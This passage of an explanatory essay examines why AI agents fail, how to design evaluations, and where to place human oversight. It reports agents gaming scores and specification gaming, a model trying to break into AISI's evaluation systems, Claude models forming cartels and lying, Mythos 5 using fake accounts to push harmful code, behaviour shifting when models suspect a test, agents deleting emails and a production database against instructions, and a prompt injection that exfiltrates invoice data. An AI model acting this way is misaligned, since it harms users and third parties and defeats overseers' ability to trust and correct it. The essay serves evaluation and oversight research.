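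Difficulty still mattered. OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the six Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes. The others also had simple environments and checkable answers, so neither the environment nor feedback can easily explain why the agents solved only that one. The agents also spent a lot of effort on other problems, which took 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens they wrote, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

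The results can't separate the effect of the environment from that of feedback, because mathematics offers both a simple environment and answers that an agent can check. The agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and OpenAI then needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it, so the agents didn't simply submit attempts to a computer until it accepted one. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem and probably caught many errors by examining one another's reasoning. This kind of checking works for a proof because a reader can judge it from the text alone, but it can't show whether customers will buy at the prices an agent sets.

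The Riemann proof rules out the simplest form of compounding, in which errors are never repaired. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right without repairs would be about 1 in 24 million. A proof that long is possible only because a checker can identify the faulty lines.

Alpöge's result also depended on a person. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts a comparison between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt each. The single-prompt results are better evidence of what agents can do alone, but a list of successes doesn't show how many prompts produced nothing.

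New theorems also don't refute the idea that agents succeed close to their training, because a new proof can use familiar methods. The Navier–Stokes result is further complicated because Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year using OpenAI's products. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see this work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

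### An experiment with a noisy score

In AI research, an agent can also work undisturbed, but it gets much worse feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train a model. The test compared their methods with a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen that invention. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

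On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Nobody deceived these agents or changed their goal, so environmental complexity is not a good explanation for their failure. Their experiments gave them feedback, but it was slow, expensive and noisy. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Rerunning a proof checker on the same proof, by contrast, gives the same result every time. The feedback explanation therefore has to account for whether an agent's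 feedback is reliable, not just whether it has any.

The need for a new idea may also have mattered. Owen and Bye could partly test this with newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the agents evidently had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

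Agents have done better when they get their score quickly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, although every winning ingredient resembled published research. In a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 did introduce innovations, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings.

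So quick feedback seems to help agents most when they combine and refine known ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a related contrast between agents' skill at verifiable tasks and their lack of creativity and judgement in open-ended research. It leaves open whether more targeted training could overcome these limits.

### Easy questions with no environment at all

Models also fail when there is hardly any environment. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered each question in a single reply without tools, so they couldn't delete anything and didn't have to deal with anyone.

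About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, most often misjudged positions or directions, or miscounted objects. Extra thinking did little to prevent these. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues recorded how often a model answered all four correctly on four tries each. With more thinking, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

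People and models found different questions hard. Among the questions Kelly and colleagues first considered, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics (76%), while models showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 narrower question types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so what people find difficult would be a misleading guide to where models fail here. But the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so we can't tell from this test how common such failures are, or how what people find hard compares in general with what models find hard.

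Failures caused by an agent's poor vision could easily be mistaken for effects of a complex environment. Many agents work from screenshots, and a busier screen has more items to miscount or confuse. A researcher who found more failures on cluttered screens might conclude that the complexity had made planning too hard for the agent, when the agent had misread a button's position.

The test also bears on two of the other explanations. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle in which a key detail had changed. This fits the idea that models do worse on problems unlike those in their training. Errors also accumulated almost as fast as p^n implies. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a typical question correctly all four times in 93.8% of cases. If its errors on the four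 variants were independent, it would get all 16 answers right 77.4% of the time, and it did so 80.5% of the time. However, the model started each answer from scratch, so it couldn't notice and correct earlier mistakes, as an agent often can.

### Looking for the cause in METR's tasks

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt combines several of these ideas. He thinks agents do best on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need much novelty. A 2026 analysis tested this view and several others on METR's tasks, in three steps.

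1. GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each task with the same tools an agent would have. It judged about 25 factors, mostly as present or absent, including whether the agent could cheaply check its score, whether it could recover from any mistake, and whether known approaches would be enough.
2. For each of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), the analyst compared the success rate on a task with the rate that the model's time-horizon curve predicted, much as Kwa and colleagues had done for messiness.
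3. The analyst averaged these deviations over the four models and used three different measures to see whether any factor went with easier or harder tasks.

Almost none of the factors had a significant effect in the expected direction. Before the full analysis, the analyst had named three as the most promising. One of them combined an easy way to check progress with no need for new ideas, which is Greenblatt's view without the restriction to software engineering. All three had small, uncertain effects, and one pointed in the wrong direction. Among the remaining factors, only the sufficiency of known approaches had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely passed on one of the three measures. The correction for testing so many factors was strict, but few would have passed without it.

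The analyst still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons to doubt the test. All the tasks were software tasks that a computer can score, so they may have been too similar. Some factors were vaguely defined, and reducing them to yes or no discarded information. GPT-5.4 judged the tasks without seeing model solutions, and the analyst checked only some of its judgements. Models scored zero when they cheated, even on tasks they might have been able to solve honestly. Errors in the human completion times would also distort the deviations, because the curves depend on those times.

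A null result with such wide margins of error is weak evidence against Greenblatt's view. It doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues' finding about messiness either, because many small effects can be detectable together when none is detectable alone, and because they tested older models. But the new result makes it harder to claim that any one feature, such as feedback, explains where agents fail on METR's tasks.

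None of these tasks involves a multi-turn conversation with a person (METR, 2026), so no analysis of them could have found an effect of interacting with customers or colleagues.

The analyst guesses from reading the transcripts that what matters most is how close a task is to a model's training and whether the agent can improve its answer in small, measurable steps. These two factors are hard to tell apart because developers can most easily train models on tasks they can score. METR faced the same problem in explaining why agents did better on a set of tasks called MirrorCode. It suggested that those tasks have precise, checkable specifications, that companies already train on similar ones, or both.

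### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the environment, researchers need to vary the two independently. These invented success rates illustrate what they might find for the same task.

| Setting | If feedback is the cause | If the environment is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, with a quick check | 90% | 90% |
| Simple, without one | 55% | 87% |
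| Complex, with a quick check | 87% | 55% |
| Complex, without one | 52% | 52% |

Comparing a mathematical proof with a shop uses only the top and bottom rows, where both columns match. Testing the two middle rows would settle the question. For example, researchers could take away an agent's tests on a self-contained coding task, and automatically report the true state of a customer's phone after every step to the agent guiding that customer.

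Testing whether distance from training explains the failures would take a different experiment. Researchers could invent a business with rules that no model has seen and build a simple and a complex version of it. They would then train one copy of an open model on each version, for the same length of time, and test each copy on the version it was trained on. If both did equally well, distance from training would be enough to explain the failures. If the copy trained on the complex version did worse, the environment would have an effect of its own, at least for that amount of training.

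To test whether complexity stands in for permissions, researchers could run the same tasks in simple and complex sandboxes and count every harmful command the agent attempts, including those the sandbox blocks. If the rates were equal, complexity would not be causing the mistakes, and differences in harm would come from what the agent is allowed to do.

Researchers could test compounding most easily by giving agents tasks with the same number of steps in a simple and a complex environment, introducing the same mistake at the fifth step, and measuring how often agents repair it. If agents repaired it equally often in both environments, and the tasks failed equally often, the number of steps would be the better explanation. If they repaired it less often in the complex environment, the environment would be contributing to failures by making mistakes harder to find or undo.

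To test the effect of unstated instructions, someone who knows the work could write down every relevant fact and preference while the other parties stay involved. They would have to leave out the solution, since an instruction such as "book the patient at 3 p.m. today" does the agent's job for it. Some failures would probably remain, because a customer might change their mind halfway through, and nobody could have written down the new preference at the start.

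## How should evaluations be designed if the environment matters?

Researchers can measure the effect of the environment by giving agents the same tasks in a plain setting and in versions that each add one feature. Most evaluations instead compare different tasks or, like Sierra's phone-support experiment, change several features at once. This method needs hundreds of runs per version, and its results may still mislead if the model behaves differently when a setting looks like a test.

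### One task in four versions

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's $1,200 invoice, minus an agreed $50 discount. The address book also lists another company with almost the same name.

| Version | Setting | What a lower success rate would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | One folder holds the invoice and the discount agreement, and the agent can cancel a payment for an hour | |
| Second party | The supplier's clerk emails to ask for the full $1,200 | The agent gives way to someone whose interests differ from the user's |
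| Mid-task change | The folder first holds an outdated invoice for $1,400, and the current one arrives when the agent opens the payment form | The agent doesn't revise a plan it has begun |
| Irreversible action | The bank sends every payment at once | The agent relies on fixing its mistakes afterwards |

The correct result in every version is a payment of $1,150 to the right supplier. If the new invoice led to a different final amount, researchers would be comparing two different tasks. The clerk also has no information that the agent needs. If only the clerk knew about the discount, that version would add hidden information as well as another party.

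The company with the similar name has to appear in every version, because making payments irreversible can lower the success rate only if agents sometimes pay the wrong company. In the plain version, an agent that notices this mistake within the hour can cancel the payment and still succeed.

Researchers would then run harder jobs, such as checking 60 invoices against delivery records before paying them, through the same four versions. This would let them estimate every coefficient in the first section's formula. Comparing hard and easy jobs in the plain version gives b, and comparing easy jobs with and without a feature gives c. If a mid-task change triples the odds of failure on easy jobs but multiplies them by six on hard ones, d is ln(6/3), or about 0.69, which supports the joint claim for that feature.

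### The number of runs

To tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one, researchers need about 390 independent runs of each version. That number gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding one if there is none (the 5% level). A common approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (difference)²

where p is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p = 0.55 and a difference of 0.10, n is 388. Smaller effects and interactions take many more runs:

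| Aim | Total runs |
| --- | --- |
| Detect a 10-point effect of one feature | about 780 |
| Detect a 10-point effect of each of three features, adding one at a time | about 1,560 |
| Detect a 5-point effect of each of three features, adding one at a time | about 6,260 |
| Detect whether one feature costs 10 points more on hard jobs than on easy ones | about 3,100 |

Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, because a model usually gets the same outcome each time. Running ten tasks 39 times each therefore provides far less information than running 390 tasks once each.

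Using the same tasks in both versions reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences between tasks cancel out. Suppose 15% of tasks fail only when the feature is present and 5% fail only when it is absent. The effect is still 10 points, but it would take only about 155 tasks, run once in each version, to detect it.

Researchers can also save runs by testing the three features in all eight combinations. Each feature is then present in half the runs, so a total of about 780 runs gives 390 with each feature and 390 without it. This measures each feature's average effect across the combinations, which may differ from its effect when it is the only one present.

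### Succeeding every time

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly. The measure pass^k is the chance that all of k tries succeed. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, compared with 66% for an agent that succeeds on 95%. A feature of the environment that lowers success from 95% to 90% therefore looks minor in an average but matters a great deal to someone who needs eight successes in a row. Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k tries, which is over 99.99% at both success rates when k is eight.

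Researchers have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If an agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its average success rate is 90% and so is its pass^8. *Humanity's First Exam* used a stricter test that also required success on close variants of each question.

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in other ways, using twelve measures that cover four aspects of it. They tested agents on GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and reasoning, and on the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

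| Aspect | What the researchers did | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents often failed tasks they could solve, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, renamed fields and made tools fail with a probability of 20% | Rewording caused more trouble than broken tools |
| Predictability | Asked agents to rate their confidence after each task | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
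| Safety | Had a language model check each run for broken rules | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three aspects into an overall score but report safety separately. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look safe in an average.

An agent's reliability in one kind of work poorly predicts its reliability in another. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that an agent can be reliable at open-ended reasoning but struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. Over two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the GAIA benchmark.

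If other parties were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite result, since only the customer-service tasks involve a customer. The result fits better with the explanation that agents struggle with open-ended tasks. But the two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. Measuring reliability on all four versions of the same task would be a fairer test.

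*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that agents' rankings also shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. It recommends breaking down the variation in scores to check whether one agent is better in general or only on certain tasks.

### Checking a benchmark against incidents

Incident reports can't supply failure rates, but they can identify situations that a benchmark leaves out. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a security benchmark, by labelling its cases the same way as the incidents in their registry. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks, making 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction.

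| Where the agent works | InjecAgent cases |
| --- | --- |
| Office assistants | 434 |
| Web browsers | 434 |
| Coding tools | 186 |
| The registry's nine other settings, such as groups of agents and stored memories | 0 |

The benchmark covers three of the registry's twelve settings, or "surfaces". Every case involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's incidents happened without one, so an agent that resists all 1,054 attacks could still delete a database when no one is attacking it.

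InjecAgent was designed to study planted instructions, so the gaps aren't mistakes, but they matter if a company treats a good score as general evidence of safety. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells security products for agents, but anyone can check whether a benchmark case includes an attacker.

To fill such gaps, evaluators could turn incidents into tests. For the PocketOS case, they could give an agent a routine job and an access token that also lets it delete the production database, then count how often it tries to delete it. They shouldn't write tests in proportion to the number of reports, though, because that number depends heavily on who publishes them.

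### What automatic grading leaves out

Code can pass every automatic test and still be unfit to add to a project, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or duplicates something the project already has. This may be why agents' work scored lower with human reviewers than on automatic tests in METR's 2025 comparison.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark to test whether a project's maintainers would merge a change into their code. For the original version, described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and defined what they would accept. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition reports that the benchmark has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

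The best models still score below 50% on the latest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the benchmark's launch in October 2026, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A solution earns partial credit for meeting weighted criteria but gets zero if it fails any essential one, so these scores aren't the shares of changes that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports a simple pass rate separately.

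FrontierCode tests whether agents can work out requirements that a request doesn't state. If the user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough agent should fix both. Many other benchmarks state every requirement. For instance, the instructions for one Terminal-Bench task list which functions the agent can ignore and require its code to be at least 5,000 times faster than the original.

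Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on the new version of FrontierCode than on the previous one, where it scored 54.6%. This drop doesn't measure the environment's effect, because the new tasks come from more projects, have 43% more essential criteria, and have reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. Evaluators could isolate the effect of unstated requirements by giving agents the same repair once with an informal request and once with a full specification.

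Expert grading can also go wrong. If experts simply compare agents' work with the code a project adopted, they will repeat any faults in that code. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the adopted change, often because reviewers found subtle faults in it.

A grader that checks only the final result can also miss cheating. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a configuration error had made the task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A grader checking only the result would have recorded an ordinary failure. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats the count as a minimum, since the monitor may miss some cases.

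### Tests with more than one agent

Developers publish very few tests of how their models behave in groups. As of 26 August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation knew of only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. The two were Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

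Vending-Bench Arena has already proved useful by revealing that Claude models formed cartels, which testing an agent alone could hardly have shown. The models also lied and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed all three behaviours to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and they disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Research benchmarks have the same gap. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* concludes that existing environments are poorly suited to multi-agent settings. *MAC-Bench* (2026) has since added 48 tasks in business and software engineering, each made up of several interdependent pieces of work. It prescribes no roles, so the agents have to organise themselves. But the work in each task serves a common objective, whereas MAMUBench includes users who compete for scarce resources.

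### The case against richer tests

Richer tests take a long time to build and are expensive to run. If each of the 155 tasks in the matched comparison took 40 hours to write, as FrontierCode's did, writing them all would take 6,200 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Researchers can avoid much of this work by adding features to existing tasks, as Lia and Dipta did with their hazards.

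Realistic tests can also hurt people. In mid-2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a cyberattack test to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. Irreversible actions in particular belong in a sandbox, where researchers can reset the simulated bank after an agent makes a payment it can't undo.

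Sandboxes also make evaluations easier to repeat. Researchers can return a simulation to the same starting point, which they can't do with a real market or a real customer's day. Agents still vary from run to run, but researchers can measure that variation by repeating the simulation. A repeatable simulation can still be unrealistic, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* lists realism among the qualities that researchers have studied too little.

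Simulated people are a particular weakness, since an agent's score can depend heavily on which model plays the customer. Comparing versions of a task doesn't remove this error, because the plain version has no simulated person. Evaluators can use several models for the role and check the results against a smaller sample of runs with real people.

The hardest problem is that many models now suspect they are being tested and may behave better because of it. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but there is some evidence that it can.

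*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

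Reviewers in Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, as reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

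The AISI incident shows how models' awareness of being tested can make progress hard to judge. Claude Mythos 5, the most aggressive model in that test, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they were better trained or knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

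Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, and an evaluator can reasonably trust a failed safety test more than a passed one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

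An agent's suspicion that it is being tested probably distorts safety results more than skill results. An agent that recognises a test may decide not to cheat, but it still has to find the right invoice. In the four-version design, suspicion would distort the comparison most if it differed between versions. For example, a clerk's email that arrives at a convenient moment might look staged and make the agent unusually careful, which would hide part of the effect of adding a second party.

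Researchers could check whether suspecting a test changes an agent's behavior by running every version with and without peralice's added line. A change in the results would show that awareness matters, but no change would be ambiguous for a model like Mythos 5.2, which may have suspected a test even without the line. Researchers would then need to make the tasks look more like ordinary work, perhaps by building them from a company's real emails and invoices, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

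## Where should human oversight be placed?

A company should use most of its human checks on actions that affect other parties, involve shared resources or can't be undone. This can be right even if agents fail more often on hard tasks, because the value of a check depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. But people who see hundreds of requests tend to approve them without looking, so a company also needs to give agents narrow permissions and have ways to undo mistakes.

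### Fifty checks for a thousand actions

If difficulty predicts failure, people should review the output of hard tasks. If the strong claim is right, they should review exposed actions, meaning those that reach another party, touch a shared resource or can't be undone. If the joint claim is right, they should prioritise actions that are both hard and exposed, and if the weaker claim is right, they should weigh both difficulty and exposure.

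The harm that one check prevents on average is

failure rate × harm per failure × share of failures that the reviewer catches

In a hypothetical company, agents take 1,000 actions a day and staff can check 50. Contained actions are reversible and affect only the user's own work. Of the day's actions, 20 are hard and exposed, 80 are easy and exposed, and 200 are hard but contained. The other 700 are easy and contained, and 1% of them fail. A failure costs $100 if the action is contained and $1,000 if it is exposed. We first assume that reviewers catch every failure among the actions they check.

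Checking the 20 hard, exposed actions is a good start under every assumption in the table. The last two columns show how much harm all 50 checks prevent each day, depending on where the other 30 checks are used.

| Assumption | Failure rate: hard, contained | Failure rate: easy, exposed | Failure rate: hard, exposed | Other 30 on hard, contained actions | Other 30 on easy, exposed actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
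| Only difficulty matters | 20% | 1% | 20% | $4,600 | $4,300 |
| Strong claim | 1% | 10% | 10% | $2,030 | $5,000 |
| Weaker claim | 5% | 4% | 18% | $3,750 | $4,800 |
| Joint claim | 2% | 2% | 30% | $6,060 | $6,600 |

Under the joint claim, the first 20 checks prevent $6,000 of harm, so the company could skip the other 30 and lose little.

Checking exposed actions prevents more harm in this table largely because their failures cost ten times as much. Checking a hard, contained action is better only if it is more than ten times as likely to fail as an easy, exposed one. If every failure cost $1,000, the weaker claim would favour using the other 30 checks on hard work, where they would prevent $1,500 of harm instead of $1,200. A faulty analysis could easily cost $1,000 if a company bases an investment on it.

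Reviewers also miss some failures. They can see in seconds that a payment is going to the wrong supplier, but may have to redo a hard analysis to find an error in it. Suppose they catch 60% of failures in easy actions and 25% in hard ones. Then even if only difficulty affects how often agents fail, a check prevents $6 of harm on an easy, exposed action and $5 on a hard, contained one. For some hard work, such as formal proofs, a computer can do the checking instead.

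Reviewing finished work also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions the agent took along the way. A manager can reject a report but can't unsend the emails the agent sent while writing it.

### How people oversee agents now

Irreversible actions seem rare enough for people to check them, at least in small deployments. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the hypothetical company with 1,000 actions a day would have eight irreversible ones and could check them all. A company with a million actions a day would have 8,000.

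Nearly half of the calls involved software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of their code, so the share may be higher in other fields. About 80% of the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

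Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that people delegate more as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching it work and interrupting when needed, though they may also be giving it harder tasks that need more correction.

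People seem to be less involved when agents work on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Someone who blames failure on difficulty would recommend the opposite, but the lower involvement isn't necessarily careless, since approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

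### Do approval points work?

An approval point lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, but only if the software makes the agent wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Without an enforced wait, a person has to notice the problem and interrupt in time. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds.

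Even when the agent waits for approval, people may give it without looking. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers coded with the agent, and one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. One person making all 50 of the hypothetical company's checks in a row might therefore catch very little by the end.

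An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions.

People who tire of approval requests may switch approval off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

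Reviewing finished work is tiring too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, which suggests they hadn't become easier to approve, although size is only a rough measure of difficulty.

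Better information can help human reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the user's agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless to anyone who sees only that step.

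Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and the full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
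| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two displays contain the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them may be due to chance. Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they also took about twice as long as they did with a short description. Each volunteer judged only 12 requests, so Hossain and colleagues couldn't tell whether the benefit would last over hundreds of requests.

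People who set an agent's rules in advance often postpone the decision by choosing to be asked each time. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions during a trip. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions. Those who first set a rule for each kind of action (allow, ask or never) blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups' members, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules.

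People do object when a request gives them something to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some users may just prefer another approach. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These positions are compatible if users approve only a few actions, ones whose consequences they can see.

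### Pauses, permissions and undo

Software can pause an agent and call a person only when something looks wrong. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked each tool call for problems such as a missing customer ID or a skipped step. The agent received feedback and tried again, and the software alerted a person only if the agent kept failing. These checks recovered 19.9% of failures with false alarms in 0.5% of cases, so they saved people a lot of attention but left most failures unfixed. Paliskara and colleagues' rule that agents must read their messages before ordering is a similar pause.

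Anthropic and OpenAI both decide which actions need review mainly by what the actions can affect, not by how hard the task is. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's agent can read files and edit the current project freely, while an automated reviewer checks most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent at OpenAI that reviews actions crossing a sandbox's boundary.

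Willison (2026) agrees that automated review beats constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone's attention and work however fast the agent acts. If PocketOS's access token had covered only web domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database.

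Permissions can't stop every unwanted action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. Agents also look for another route when someone refuses a request. If permissions are too narrow for the job, users may remove them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

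Undoing an agent's actions reduces the harm of a mistake but doesn't prevent it. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the state of a system before any destructive action. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the environment and the agent's working context, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. *POLAR* (2026) describes other systems that reverse a series of actions from last to first, for example by cancelling a hotel and then the flight booked before it.

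Being able to undo an agent's actions can prevent almost as much harm as human checks. Under the weaker claim, the hypothetical company leaves 50 easy, exposed actions unchecked each day, with an expected harm of $40 each. If undo lowered the cost of a failure from $1,000 to $100 for half of these actions, it would prevent $900 of harm a day. The 30 checks on actions of the same kind prevent $1,200. The $900 estimate assumes that someone notices each failure in time to reverse it.

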